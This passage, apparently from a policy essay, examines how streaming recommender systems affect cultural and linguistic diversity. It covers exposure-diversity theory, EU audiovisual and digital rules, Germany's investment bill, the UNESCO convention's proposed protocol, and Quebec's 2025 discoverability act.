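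Glen Coulthard, who writes about Indigenous peoples and colonialism, questions whether Indigenous peoples should seek this kind of recognition at all. He argues that Taylor imagines equals who need one another's respect, while a colonial state doesn't need the respect of the people whose land it took. Coulthard wants Indigenous peoples to affirm their own worth and revive their own practices instead. Musicians who depend on a foreign company's playlist for visibility have a similar reason for caution, since the company can drop them from it. But a community can run its own radio station and still ask Spotify for fair treatment, so his objection is better as a warning against dependence than as a reason to leave recommenders as they are.

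### Nationality and variety

Governments often try to protect culture by favouring works from their own country or region. An advocate of cultural diversity, writing for the United Nations (2024), cites a finding that American works account for 61.2% of viewing time on streaming platforms in Europe, and works from outside the United States and Europe for 8.3%. European works therefore account for the other 30.5%, and the entropy across the three categories is 1.25 bits.

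Suppose a quota raises the European share of viewing by 8.3 percentage points. If American works lose all of those points, entropy rises to 1.31 bits. If works from the rest of the world lose them instead, their share falls to zero and entropy drops to 0.96 bits. European producers gain the same amount of viewing in both cases, so their gain can't show whether audiences see a wider range of works.

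A rule based on nationality also treats a Danish copy of an American talent show the same as a documentary in Faroese. Defenders of the rule can reply that officials can check nationality much more easily than originality, and that distinctive local works need local writers, crews and studios, which ordinary commercial shows help keep in business. These are reasonable arguments for supporting production, but weaker ones for a recommendation quota, because a service could also count languages, styles and works from other regions.

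A quota that covers only the catalogue also doesn't guarantee exposure. The chapter *Exposure diversity as a new cultural policy objective in the digital age* casts doubt on whether policies aimed at supply are workable or efficient online, although such policies may still pay producers.

### What exposure is supposed to achieve

Before a service can measure whether it shows people enough variety, someone has to say what the variety is for. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, treat diversity as a means to other ends and show how the design changes with the theory of democracy behind it:

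| Purpose | What to recommend | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | Options that suit the user, with settings she can change | Satisfaction, awareness of the options, use of the settings |
| Public debate | Different viewpoints, brought into contact with one another | Engagement with opposing views |
| Challenging the powerful | Minority and critical voices, deliberately favoured | Visibility of those voices, political participation and change |

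Suppose a Danish viewer opens a film service. If the purpose is autonomy, the service might offer her an optional setting for more films from Greenland. If the purpose is to encourage debate, it might pair a Danish film about colonial rule in Greenland with a Greenlandic one. If the purpose is to challenge established views, it might put the Greenlandic film first, even though she would probably have preferred something else. In an article for the London School of Economics, Helberger likewise notes that a service meant to find audiences for marginalised groups should give them priority over general-interest content.

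Helberger and colleagues don't choose one purpose over the others. They expect commercial services to serve autonomy and, to some extent, debate, and suggest that public broadcasters and other non-profit media could give space to voices people rarely encounter elsewhere. They were mainly concerned with news, where it makes sense to speak of opposing sides. A love song in Greenlandic doesn't oppose one in Danish, so the autonomy and minority-voice purposes carry over to music better than the debate purpose does. Helberger's 2011 article also describes the aim of helping people discover other cultures and relate them to their own lives, which suits culture well.

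The purpose also determines how much it matters if people dislike what they hear. The trial by Porcaro and colleagues gives little reason to expect that people will come to appreciate music through exposure, and Helberger accepts that nobody can force people to choose diversely. A listener who tries fado and hates it has still learned about an option, so the exposure may have served her autonomy. But a small scene can't survive on listeners who skip its songs, and a minority gains little recognition from listeners who resent hearing its music. Anyone who defends diversity as a way to sustain small scenes or recognize minorities therefore needs evidence of what people do after the exposure, not just a count of what the service showed them.

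Helberger and colleagues also consider when a push towards variety becomes manipulation. They draw on Hansen and Jespersen, who distinguish influences by whether people can see them and whether they work through reflection or habit. A message such as "You've played songs in only one language this month" is visible and prompts reflection. Playing a Welsh song automatically, with a label that explains why, is visible but relies on habit. Raising the song's score without telling the listener is hidden influence, the only kind that counts as psychological manipulation on this account.

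### Preserving, not eroding and promoting

People who agree that cultural diversity matters may still disagree about what a service should do about it. Suppose Welsh songs make up 4% of the music that subscribers in Wales choose for themselves, but only 2% of what the service recommends to them. A duty not to erode diversity would require the service to raise Welsh music's share of recommendations to about 4%. A permission to promote diversity would let the service go further, perhaps to 6%, if it told listeners. A duty to preserve diversity would require the service to maintain whatever audience the Welsh music scene needs, even if subscribers lost interest and chose Welsh songs only 1% of the time.

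The duty not to erode cultural diversity is the easiest to defend. Even someone who cares only about listeners' preferences should be uneasy about a service that recommends half as much Welsh music as people choose. Choosing a baseline is difficult because matching the 4%, like calibration, could preserve the effects of past recommendations. A service could estimate those effects by giving a random group of subscribers fewer recommendations for several years, but the group would still live among people whose tastes the recommender had influenced.

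Allowing services to promote cultural diversity doesn't require much more argument. Spotify already boosts songs in return for a commission, so it would be odd to forbid a service from openly boosting songs in a particular language. Kymlicka's argument about fairness and Hume's about cultural literacy both give good reasons to do so.

Dworkin comes closest to defending a duty to preserve culture, but he places that duty on the political community rather than on companies. It also covers the richness of the cultural structure as a whole, not every scene within it. If the duty applied to a single scene, it would have no obvious limit. The more listeners turned away from Welsh music, the more the service would have to recommend it to people who had already tried it and rejected it. Schools, archives and grants to musicians could keep the tradition available to later generations without adding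 it to anyone's playlist.

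## What European Union law asks of recommendation

The European Union has a duty to promote cultural diversity but little power to legislate for it. Article 167 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to contribute to "the flowering of the cultures of the Member States" and to take culture into account in its other policies. The same article forbids the Union to harmonise national laws for cultural purposes. The Union can pay for translations and make recommendations to governments, but it can't use Article 167 to require every member state to make Spotify promote Estonian songs. Clarke and colleagues describe the Union's powers over culture as only supportive.

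EU lawmakers have mostly worked around this limit by regulating the market. Their main tool is the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and video on demand. The directive is based on two treaty articles on the freedom to set up businesses and provide services across borders, according to the European Commission's November 2025 call for evidence, *Audiovisual Media Services Directive*. The Commission lists preserving cultural diversity as one of the directive's seven goals, alongside fair competition and the protection of children. Because the directive is market law, a service can object that a national cultural rule restricts its business more than the cultural benefit justifies, a problem Germany has recently run into.

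### Thirty per cent of the catalogue

The directive requires broadcasters, where practicable, to give European works more than half of their airtime, excluding news, sport, games and advertising. A channel shows everyone the same programme at the same time, so its airtime is a fair measure of what it shows people. Video on demand has no airtime, so since a 2018 revision the directive has required each on-demand service to make European works at least 30% of its catalogue and to give them prominence, that is, to make them easy to see in its interface.

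Under the Commission's guidelines, a film counts as one title, and so does a whole season of a series. A service that operates in several countries has to reach 30% European titles in each national catalogue, so extra European titles in Poland can't make up for a shortage in Ireland.

The directive exempts services with a low turnover or a small audience. The guidelines suggest exempting companies with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover, and services with less than 1% of a country's video-on-demand audience. A member state can also waive the rule where a service's theme makes it impractical, as it might for a service that offers only Japanese animation.

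The directive defines "European" works more broadly than the Commission's discoverability study, which counted only works from the EU. The directive also accepts works from other European countries that have joined a Council of Europe convention on television, including the United Kingdom. A service could therefore meet the whole 30% with British titles and none in Danish, Greek or Polish.

Member states may set stricter rules for services based on their territory. France requires 60% of a service's catalogue to be European works and 40% to be works originally in French. A service can meet both minimums with 40% European works in French and only 20% European works in all other languages. But under the directive's country-of-origin principle, a service follows the rules of the country where it is based. Netflix has its European base in the Netherlands, so the French catalogue quota does not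 bind it, even for its subscribers in France.

### Titles and viewing

A video-on-demand service can meet a catalogue quota for European works even if its viewers mostly watch other titles. European works reportedly make up about 33% of titles on such services but only 18–20% of viewing. Reports credit both figures to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body in Strasbourg that collects data on film and television. If the two figures are comparable, the average European title gets about half as much viewing as the average title from elsewhere.

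The 33% of titles and the 18–20% of viewing may not be comparable. The viewing shares in the 2024 United Nations article leave 30.5% for European works, far above 20%. The difference is probably due to British series, which are popular and which some counts leave out. If the 33% includes British titles and the 18–20% does not, comparing them greatly exaggerates the gap. If European works get 30.5% of viewing, the average European title is watched about nine tenths as much as the average title from elsewhere.

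Counting by title also creates a gap between the European share of a catalogue's titles and the European share of its hours. Suppose a catalogue contains 300 European films, each two hours long, and 700 American seasons, each eight hours long. European works are 30% of the titles but only 600 of the 6,200 hours, so even people who picked hours at random would spend only about a tenth of their time on European works. A service that wanted to meet the quota cheaply could license old films in bulk, and it would then have little reason to recommend them.

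For these reasons, low viewing is not enough to show that recommenders hide European works, but it does show that a regulator who checks only the catalogue learns very little about exposure.

### Prominence when every screen is different

The prominence rule is the part of the directive closest to regulating recommendation, but it sets no numerical requirement. The preamble suggests several ways to comply: a section for European works linked from the home page, a way to search for them, advertising campaigns that feature them, or a minimum share of European works among the titles the service promotes, for example in banners.

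A regulator can check for a European section or a search option by opening one account. But the regulator learns little from either about the rows at the top of the home page, which the recommender fills differently for each subscriber. A section called "European cinema" might be thirty rows down, where hardly anyone scrolls.

A small random sample is enough to estimate the average across many screens. Suppose the European share of the top twenty places varies from none to most, depending on the subscriber, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A random sample of 100 subscribers' screens would then usually give the average to within three points. But a random sample is hard to get. A regulator can open test accounts, as researchers have done on Spotify, but the accounts' invented viewing histories may not resemble any real subscriber's. It could also ask volunteers to share their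 screens, but volunteers tend to be unusually interested in the subject.

The most practical method is probably to require the service to log a random sample of the home pages it generates and give them to the regulator without personal details. The regulator could compare some of these pages with volunteers' screens to detect tampering. It would also need to give more weight to the parts of the page that people look at most.

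Even perfect measurements would not settle whether European works are prominent, because the directive does not specify what to compare them against. If European works filled 25% of the top places, that would be less than their share of a catalogue that was 30% European, but more than their 18–20% share of viewing. The directive also does not specify whether every subscriber should see some European works. With these questions open, "prominence" mostly means having the right sections and search tools.

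### Germany's investment duty

Governments can also require streaming services to pay for European works. The directive lets a member state extend this requirement to services based elsewhere in the EU, as long as it is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg* that France has required services since 2021 to spend at least 20% of their French revenue on European productions in French.

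The German government adopted its own bill in May 2026. It would require larger services aimed at the German market to invest 8% of their annual net revenue in European film and television. It also sets minimum shares for particular kinds of new work and requires some rights to return to independent producers. The bill would probably cover eleven streaming providers. According to the Bundestag's *Investitionsabgabe für Streamingdienste und TV-Sender* (2026), it also covers public and private broadcasters that run their own video-on-demand service.

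In September, the Commission asked for changes. According to Rudl, it suspected that the bill was less about cultural and linguistic diversity than about strengthening Germany as a place to make films. It questioned why the duty apparently left out ordinary television channels and wanted better evidence for the amount each company would have to pay. heise online's *Bedenken aus Brüssel* (2026) adds that the Commission found the quotas and the return of rights too restrictive for the services.

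The size of the duty can't be the whole problem, since the French one is two and a half times as large. The purpose also matters. Under EU law, protecting culture can justify a restriction on trade, but helping a domestic industry is much less likely to. In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Spanish law that made broadcasters spend part of their revenue on films in Spain's official languages. Most of the money went to Spanish producers, but films qualified by their language, and the court accepted the defence of multilingualism as a legitimate aim.

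The Commission's distinction is sensible. An English-language thriller shot in Munich would employ German crews but add almost nothing to the variety of languages on screen, while a documentary in Sorbian, a Slavic minority language spoken in eastern Germany, would employ few people but add to that variety. Supporters of the German bill have given the Commission some reason to suspect that it serves other aims. In dpa-AFX's *Weimer erwartet Schub für deutsche Filme und Serien* (2026), Wolfram Weimer, the culture and media minister, predicts that the bill will lead to many more German films and series. Menschen Machen Medien's *Streamingdienste brauchen Standards* (2026) reports that the union ver.di wants the law to do more for working conditions on film sets. Both aims may be worthwhile, but they are different from cultural diversity. Supporting the film industry and protecting cultural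 diversity still overlap, because a country can't have distinctive films without people who know how to make them.

In a press release, the WKÖ (2026), Austria's chamber of commerce, warns that a similar Austrian plan, with a duty of up to 12% of revenue, would inevitably raise subscription prices. It also objects that the plan would burden many Austrian providers while leaving out large platforms that don't legally count as on-demand services. The second objection seems stronger. If viewers spend their time on an exempt platform, a duty on its competitors puts those competitors at a disadvantage without changing what the exempt platform recommends.

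The effect on prices is easy to overstate. If a subscription brings in €10 a month and the service already spends 5% of its revenue on works that qualify, an 8% duty would require it to spend another 30 cents a month per subscription, and it would get films and series in return. MPA EMEA's *Germans Oppose Government's Proposed Investment Obligation on Streamers*, from November 2026, reports that 70% of 1,000 Germans surveyed were concerned about higher costs. MPA EMEA, which represents major film studios and streaming companies, ran the survey with a consultancy. Most people would express concern about paying more for anything, so the result is poor evidence that they would refuse a small increase in exchange for more local films.

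The bill has moved slowly since the Commission's opinion. A Bundestag committee questioned eight experts in October, then postponed its final deliberation. The Social Democrats insisted in an early November press release, *Investitionsverpflichtung* (2026), that the bill was ready to pass.

An investment duty affects which works are made, not who sees them. A service that has had to pay for a German film has some commercial reason to find it an audience, but it could also treat the film as a cost of doing business and let it go unrecommended.

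### Music and books

No EU law sets a quota or a prominence rule for European songs or books. On 17 January 2024, the European Parliament voted by 532 to 61 to ask for action on music. Its non-binding resolution, *Cultural diversity and the conditions for authors* (2024), notes that streaming services had no obligation to promote European music or to be transparent about their recommendation tools.

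The Parliament asked the Commission for a legal framework to make European music visible and prominent on streaming services. It wanted the framework to include diversity indicators, so that an independent body could assess how visible European works are and how much they vary in genre, language and their authors' independence. It also asked the Commission to monitor playlists, interfaces and recommender systems regularly, but only to "reflect on the possibility" of quotas after collecting more data.

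Monitoring recommendations directly would avoid a weakness of the video rules. A 30% catalogue quota would have almost no effect in music. Clarke and colleagues report that 184 million tracks were available in 2023 and that nearly 80 million of them had been streamed fewer than ten times. Thirty per cent of the catalogue is about 55 million tracks, so a service could in principle meet the quota entirely with songs that almost nobody plays. AI music generators would make this even easier, because a company could produce millions of "European" tracks. The Parliament noted that the large number of AI-generated uploads made prominence for European works more important, and asked for clear labels on works made purely by AI.

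A quota on recommendations would be harder to satisfy with filler, but the service would have to identify which songs are European. The resolution calls on the industry to record who wrote and performed each track as soon as it is created. That seems a necessary first step, since many streams on Deezer have no country label.

The resolution also adopts many of the arguments made by authors' societies, which license songs and collect royalties for songwriters. It cites a study for their European federation, GESAC, and another from an alliance of composers to support the claim that most authors and performers earn too little from streaming. Recommendations affect that income, because each recommended play earns a royalty. The Parliament condemned schemes that would force authors to accept lower royalties in exchange for visibility. Spotify's commission on prioritised songs is similar, although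 artists and labels choose whether to join.

Better pay for authors and greater diversity are different goals, though. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays, so promoting one songwriter takes income from another. If promoting a Belgian star's song displaces one by an unknown Latvian, European authors as a group earn the same and the music played becomes less varied. If it displaces an American hit, European authors gain, but most of the money may still go to a few of them. Paying authors more would require changes to how services divide revenue, which the resolution also asks the Commission to examine.

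The study the Parliament was waiting for came out in April 2026, and its recommendations are milder than those in the resolution. Clarke and colleagues propose better data, a consistent definition of "European works", and a permanent forum for platforms, creators and governments. They also want training for small companies, campaigns to interest audiences, research on fair recommender systems, and more money for translation. On regulation, they suggest "exploring prominence mechanisms" and making algorithms more transparent. These are the researchers' views, not the Commission's.

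The caution is reasonable, since the study found big gaps in the data needed to monitor visibility. But better data and a forum wouldn't oblige any service to change its recommendations. Going further would require a legal basis, and since Article 167 excludes harmonisation, a music law would probably have to rest on the EU's single-market powers, as the video rules do. The Parliament seems to have had this in mind when it stressed the need for a functioning single market in online music.

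### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024, regulates recommender systems directly. It has three main rules that bear on them:

1. An online platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria its recommender uses and why some matter more than others. If it offers users several ways to order items, they must be able to switch easily.
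2. A very large platform, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.
3. A very large platform must also assess and reduce serious risks from its systems, including risks to freedom of expression and the pluralism of the media.

The act covers only some cultural services. It defines an online platform as a service that publishes material on behalf of its users. YouTube qualifies, and so does Amazon's shop, where outside sellers list their goods. Netflix chooses and licenses its own films, so it generally falls outside the definition. A music service's licensed catalogue probably does too, although the definition may cover podcasts that users upload.

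| | EU minimum share of European works | Prominence for European works | Must explain its recommender under the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 30% of titles | Yes, with no set amount | Generally no |
| YouTube videos from users | None | No | Yes |
| Licensed music on Spotify | None | No | Probably not |
| Books in Amazon's shop | None | No | Yes |

No service in the table has both a cultural duty and a duty to explain its recommendations, and explaining recommendations doesn't require a service to diversify them. A video platform could meet the first two rules by stating truthfully that it ranks videos by how long each user is likely to watch, and by offering a switch to turn personalisation off. It could do both without recommending a single video in Maltese. Knowing why they never saw one would help users who want to look for Maltese videos, but not those who have never thought of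 looking.

Turning off profiling might even make viewing less diverse. The simplest list without profiling shows everyone the same popular items, and Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that switching to such a list would sharply reduce diversity on Netflix. The rule is worth having because it protects people who don't want a company to profile them, but it is unlikely to help small cultures.

The rule on risks has more potential. Its list of fundamental rights is open-ended, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes an article on respect for cultural, religious and linguistic diversity. A lawyer could argue that a recommender that made works in a minority language hard to find posed a risk the platform should address. However, that article addresses the EU's institutions, not companies, and the act does not mention the variety of songs or films as a separate risk. Clarke and colleagues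 conclude that the EU's digital laws don't regulate discoverability directly, but create conditions in which diverse works can surface more fairly. They are clearly right about the lack of regulation, but the fairer conditions are a hope that depends on people using the explanations and settings.

### The review of the audiovisual directive

The directive requires the Commission to evaluate it by 19 December 2026 and to propose changes "where appropriate". In its call for evidence, the Commission planned a proposal for the third quarter of 2026 and set out three options: leave the directive alone, adjust certain rules, or replace it with a broader EU law on content. The second option would probably cover prominence, advertising, influencers and the protection of minors. The Commission also said it would examine whether the promotion of European works still achieves its aims.

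Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026) reported on 23 November that a vice-president of the Commission had postponed the proposed revision to the first quarter of 2027. The delay does not necessarily breach the December deadline, which strictly speaking applies to the evaluation.

National regulators advise the Commission through the European Media Board. *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD* (2026) sets out their proposals from July. The board would keep the quotas and the prominence rule for European works. It also wants to rethink the definition of a European work, gather the data in the Observatory's database, and let member states continue to set their own shares for national, regional or independent productions.

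The board calls the quotas effective. That may be true of catalogues, but the viewing figures are too inconsistent to show whether the quotas have changed what people watch. Combining the data would help most if services had to report what they recommend as well as what they stock. Without data on recommendations, the database would measure compliance with the 30% rule more accurately but leave out most of what matters to viewers.

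The board does mention recommender systems and AI-driven interfaces, but in connection with services of general interest, such as public broadcasters. It wants these services to be easier to find, but would let each member state decide whether to have a scheme for this. Such a scheme could help a viewer find a Danish public broadcaster's app on a smart television, but it would not affect which films Netflix recommends to her.

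The board also suggests extending the directive to audio services "in a targeted way", after an assessment of the effects. Its examples are podcasts and radio, and do not include music streaming, where the Parliament asked for action. Even if the Commission proposes broader rules in early 2027, the Parliament and the member states would have to agree on them, and each country would then need time to change its own law.

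## The UNESCO convention and the laws of Quebec and Canada

Governments that want streaming services to promote local works often cite the convention on cultural diversity that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2005. It now has 160 parties besides the European Union, according to the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), a campaigning network of artists', producers' and publishers' organisations. The United States, where Netflix, YouTube and Amazon are based, voted against the convention and has never joined.

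The verbs in the UNESCO text show how much it asks of the states that did join:

| Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A party "may" | Regulate to protect cultural diversity, give domestic works opportunities in its own market, set rules on language, and fund artists and public broadcasters |
| Parties "shall endeavour to" | Encourage people to create and find works from their own culture, and to have access to varied works from their own country and abroad |
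| Developed countries "shall" | Give preferential treatment to artists and works from developing countries |
| Parties "shall" | Report to UNESCO every four years on what they have done |

The convention gives states broad permissions and mostly soft duties. A state that must "endeavour" to do something breaks its promise only if it doesn't try. Enforcement is also weak, and musicians and listeners can't start a case. If Senegal thought Canada was failing in its duties, the two would first negotiate, and could then ask a third party to mediate. As a last resort, Senegal could take the dispute to a conciliation commission, whose proposal Canada would have to consider "in good faith" but could reject. A state can also opt out of conciliation when it joins.

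### Why the convention says little about recommenders

The convention covers streaming, because its definition of cultural diversity includes distribution and enjoyment "whatever the means and technologies used". But it applies to the policies of governments, so it places no duty on companies such as Spotify. It was negotiated three years before Spotify opened to the public, and it sets no standard for what a service should show people. A government that ignores recommenders therefore breaks no clear rule, while one that regulates them is using a right the convention already recognises. States would need a new treaty only if they wanted to oblige each other to regulate recommendations.

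The convention also gives some support to the preference target. Its first principle is that states can protect cultural diversity only if they guarantee basic freedoms, including people's ability to choose cultural works. Another is that states that support diversity should promote openness to other cultures. A law that filled every home page with domestic songs would be hard to reconcile with either principle.

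Governments seem to be taking more interest in discoverability. Based on their four-yearly reports, UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026) reports that the share of reporting parties with measures to improve online access to domestic works or their discoverability rose from 60% in 2017–2020 to 80% in 2021–2024. But these are governments' own accounts, and the category is broad enough to include putting a national library's books online, which doesn't change any recommendations. Separate research for the same publication found that only 24% of parties have content quotas for subscription video services (62% of developed countries and 5% of developing ones). Fewer than half of parties have statistics or studies on access to digital media, so most would struggle to tell whether their measures work.

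### The February 2026 session

In December 2024, a group of 18 experts chosen by UNESCO's staff recommended an additional protocol, a separate treaty that builds on an existing one. The parties responded in June 2025 by ordering a study of the legal options. IFCCD's *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025) lists seven. Four, such as a declaration or new guidelines, would not be binding. The other three, which IFCCD classes as binding, are an amendment to the convention, an agreed interpretation of it, and a protocol.

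The convention's governing committee of 24 states discussed the study in Paris in February 2026. According to IFCCD, the committee agreed to recommend that the full Conference of Parties adopt a protocol on the digital environment. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, reports that a large majority of the convention's parties support a protocol dedicated to AI.

The most enthusiastic accounts come from campaigners. CDCE (2026), the Canadian coalition within IFCCD, reports "near-unanimous support" for adopting a protocol and counts Canada's government among the supporters. Canadian Heritage's *Minister Miller reiterates Canada's commitment to protecting its cultural sovereignty* (2026) is more guarded, calling a protocol a "legitimate tool" that Canada will consider if there is consensus among its partners. If consensus means that nobody objects, a few opponents could keep Canada from backing the protocol.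 The session was clearly a political success for the idea, but it is much easier to agree that a protocol would be useful than to agree on what it should require.

In March 2027, the Conference of Parties will consider a draft decision on the legal options. CDCE expects further approvals within the United Nations system after that. States would also need to agree on the text and ratify it, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. Amending the convention would be harder. Half of the parties would have to support discussing the amendment, two-thirds of those voting would have to adopt it, and two-thirds of all parties, or about 107, would have to ratify it before it took effect.

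A protocol could start with far fewer countries. The first to join would probably be those that already want to regulate streaming, so at first it might give their laws more legitimacy rather than change policy elsewhere.

### What the coalitions want

IFCCD wants the protocol to cover generative AI, discoverability, linguistic diversity and platform transparency. It argues that no existing binding agreement does this. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI mentions the discoverability of local works but is voluntary. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI is binding but doesn't explicitly mention cultural rights. Of the 148 national AI laws that UNESCO counted worldwide, only one puts culture at its centre.

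IFCCD's *Proposed Revision of the Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the Convention* sets out the coalitions' wishes in more detail. It comments on draft guidelines that the committee sent back for more work in February. These guidelines would be voluntary, but a protocol might well borrow from them. IFCCD wants states to ensure the "recommendation and discoverability" of original human works on platforms with recommenders and in conversational tools such as chatbots. The draft would also require transparency about recommendation algorithms.

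The discoverability clause covers only "national and local" works. Under the convention, states should also encourage access to works from other countries, so the clause addresses only half of the convention's aim. If every country followed the clause, a Portuguese singer would gain listeners in Portugal but might lose some in Poland.

Much of IFCCD's document is about copyright and jobs. IFCCD wants AI companies to get permission from creators, pay them, and disclose which works they use. It asks UNESCO to replace a proposed right for artists to use AI with a right to refuse it. It also wants to delete a line encouraging "ethical and responsible" use of AI in translation, dubbing and subtitling, arguing that the line would promote the replacement of creative professions. ECCD's *New ambition for cultural diversity and AI at UNESCO* (2026), from the European coalitions, also opens its demands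 with intellectual property and the protection of cultural professions.

These may be good policies for artists, and a culture needs people who can afford to make things. But a company could license every song it trains on and still recommend the same few hits to everyone. In translation, protecting artists can conflict with preserving diversity. Removing the line would protect translators whose work AI might replace, but it would not help the author of a Danish novel that no publisher will pay to translate. A protocol with both goals would need a rule for which comes first in such cases.

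### The figure behind Quebec's law

French-speaking governments have led much of this campaign. France and Quebec set up a joint mission on the online discoverability of French-language works in 2019. In November 2026, leaders of French-speaking countries said in the *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026) of their international organisation, OIF, that digital technology had raised fears of cultural homogenisation and linguistic uniformity. Quebec has gone further and passed a law.

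The law responds to the small share of French songs in music streaming. In 2023, 8.5% of the 10,000 most-streamed songs in Quebec were in French, although more than three-quarters of people there mainly speak French at home. Federal rules have long required French-language radio stations to choose French for at least 65% of the popular songs they play. Listeners who switch from these stations to a streaming service lose that guarantee of a French majority.

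The 8.5% is a share of songs, not plays, so the French share of listening would be higher if a few French songs were enormous hits. It also doesn't measure the effect of recommenders. Quebecers may get fewer French songs than they would like, or they may like a lot of music in English, as many people in Denmark and Germany do. As in Australia, only comparing the songs people are recommended with the songs they choose could distinguish these explanations.

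### What the act contains

Quebec's National Assembly passed the act on 12 December 2025. According to Blakes, a Canadian law firm, the act adds a right to "discoverability of and access to original French-language cultural content" to Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms. This right could let residents seek remedies against anyone who fails to respect it.

A right to find cultural works is hard to apply to a personalised list because it is unclear what would violate it. A subscriber whose list has no French songs might have a case, but the service could reply that she skipped every one it offered earlier. The right is easier to apply to a search box, since a court can check whether a search for a Quebec singer returns that singer's songs.

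The act covers online services that offer audio or video, along with makers of smart televisions and other connected devices. Including the devices makes sense because a television's home screen can determine which apps a viewer notices before any of them recommends a film. The act doesn't cover online bookshops.

Most of the important details are left to regulations. The government can decide:

- which services must register with the culture minister;
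- which works qualify as original French-language content;
- how much original French-language content, or content available in a French version, a service must offer;
- what a service must do to make French-language content discoverable, including how it recommends, promotes or displays it.

The last power sets the act apart from the EU's audiovisual rules, which require prominence but don't specify a share of recommendations. Quebec can regulate the recommender's output directly, in music as well as video. It can also set different rules for different kinds of service. A service may agree "substitute measures" with the minister if they serve the act's aims at least as well. A new office in the culture ministry is to supervise compliance.

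### Thirty per cent of what?

Quebec's new government aims for 30%, but the aim doesn't bind any service. Turning it into a rule would mean choosing what the 30% is a share of. Requiring a share of the catalogue would do as little for music in Quebec as in the EU. Reaching 30% of the 10,000 most-streamed songs would take 3,000 French songs instead of 850, but a service can't make people play them.

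A share of recommendations is something a service can control, though it may change listening less than the government hopes. Suppose that French songs make up 8.5% of all plays, both recommended and chosen. Suppose also that algorithmic recommendations lead to 19% of plays, the share that Lumeau and colleagues found among subscribers in France. If the service makes 30% of its recommendations French and people play them as readily as the others, the French share of all plays becomes

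0.19 × 30% + 0.81 × 8.5% = 12.6%

Even if every recommendation were in French, French songs would make up only about 26% of listening. The effect could be larger if people later chose songs they had first heard through a recommendation, or smaller if they skipped the recommended songs. Either way, a recommendation rule alone probably can't raise the French share from 8.5% to 30% in the short run.

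### French songs and Quebec songs

The law counts French-language works from any country, so a song by a rapper from Marseille helps a service comply as much as one by a singer from Trois-Rivières. The service will usually have far more data on the rapper, because France has more than seven times as many people as Quebec. If Page and Harrington are right that recommenders recognise a song's language but not its artist's nationality, Quebec's music could lose out to France's, as Australia's does to that of the United States. A test in smaller European countries, reported by Side-Line, also suggests this risk.

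Suppose that 9 of every 100 plays in Quebec are of songs in French, and that 6 of those 9 are by Quebec artists. If a new rule replaces four of the other 91 plays with songs from France, the French share rises to 13%, but Quebec artists who sing in French still have only 6 plays. If some of the replaced plays were of Montreal bands that sing in English, Quebec artists overall lose listeners. The rule doesn't help songs in Cree, Innu or Inuktitut either, although they add more to Quebec's variety than another hit from France would.

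The law is meant to protect French as well as Quebec's cultural heritage, and a teenager who listens to rap from Marseille is still living partly in French, so none of this makes the law a failure on its own terms. But a government that also wants to support local musicians will need to count their music separately from other music in French. That requires recordings to be well labelled. Quebec's music organisations have been working on this since 2020 through MétaMusique, a shared guide to describing recordings.

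A video service could meet a requirement set under the power over content "available in a French version" by dubbing American series, and AI has made dubbing cheap. This would help people who want to watch in French, but it would not add any Quebec stories. It is therefore more important to track the share of works originally made in French.

### The trade objection

Most of the largest services are American, so a Quebec rule would fall mainly on American companies. The UNESCO convention would give Quebec little protection if the rule were challenged under a trade agreement. Under its terms, parties should take its aims into account when they apply other treaties, but their rights and obligations under those treaties don't change. By UNESCO's count, only 3% of the 269 trade agreements concluded since 2005 explicitly mention the convention. In 2009, the World Trade Organization ruled against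 Chinese restrictions on importing and distributing foreign films, books and music, even though China had cited the convention in its defense.

Canada's agreement with the United States and Mexico is more helpful, because it exempts Canadian cultural industries from most of its rules. But if a cultural measure would break the agreement without the exemption, the United States may respond with a measure "of equivalent commercial effect". A rule that cost American services $50 million a year could therefore lead to $50 million in tariffs on Canadian goods unrelated to music.

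This is a serious objection to an expensive rule, since the people who pay for it may be farmers or factory workers who had no part in the decision. It is irrelevant to whether the rule is good for culture. A language rule is easier to defend than a nationality rule, because an American who sings in French also benefits from it. If Quebec reserved part of the French share for its own artists, it would help them more but strengthen the charge of discrimination.

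### Jurisdiction and small services

Quebec may not have the power to regulate streaming. Blakes notes that Canadian courts have long treated broadcasting as a federal matter, and that a 2023 federal law, the Online Streaming Act, explicitly brought streaming services under the Broadcasting Act. Quebec's government maintains that it may regulate culture and French-language content within the province. The UNESCO convention doesn't settle the question, because it leaves a federal state's division of powers unchanged. The central government need only recommend the convention's provisions to provinces on matters they control.

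The duties on device makers may be easier to defend in court than those on streaming services, since provinces generally regulate the sale of goods. A court might therefore strike down only the duties on streaming services.

Small specialist services have a more practical objection. A service devoted to Japanese animation or Korean drama can't offer a large share of original French works without giving up its specialty. One that streams mostly jazz or classical music would first have to find out how the rules assign a language to instrumental music. Registering, labelling a catalogue and reporting to a ministry also cost a small company proportionately more than they cost Netflix. If such services left Quebec, viewers would have fewer foreign works to choose from, and the large American services would have fewer competitors.

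The act lets the government avoid this through separate categories and substitute measures. A Korean drama service might, for example, pay for French subtitles instead of meeting a quota. Clear exemptions in the regulations would serve small companies better than individual deals with the minister, which require lawyers and are harder for outsiders to check.

### Ottawa's rules on investment

The federal government has focused on money. In May 2026, the broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), set a 15% investment rule for streaming services. In June, the government asked the CRTC to reconsider, and it issued a further decision in August. Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico was due for a joint review in July, which made it an awkward time to impose new costs on American companies.

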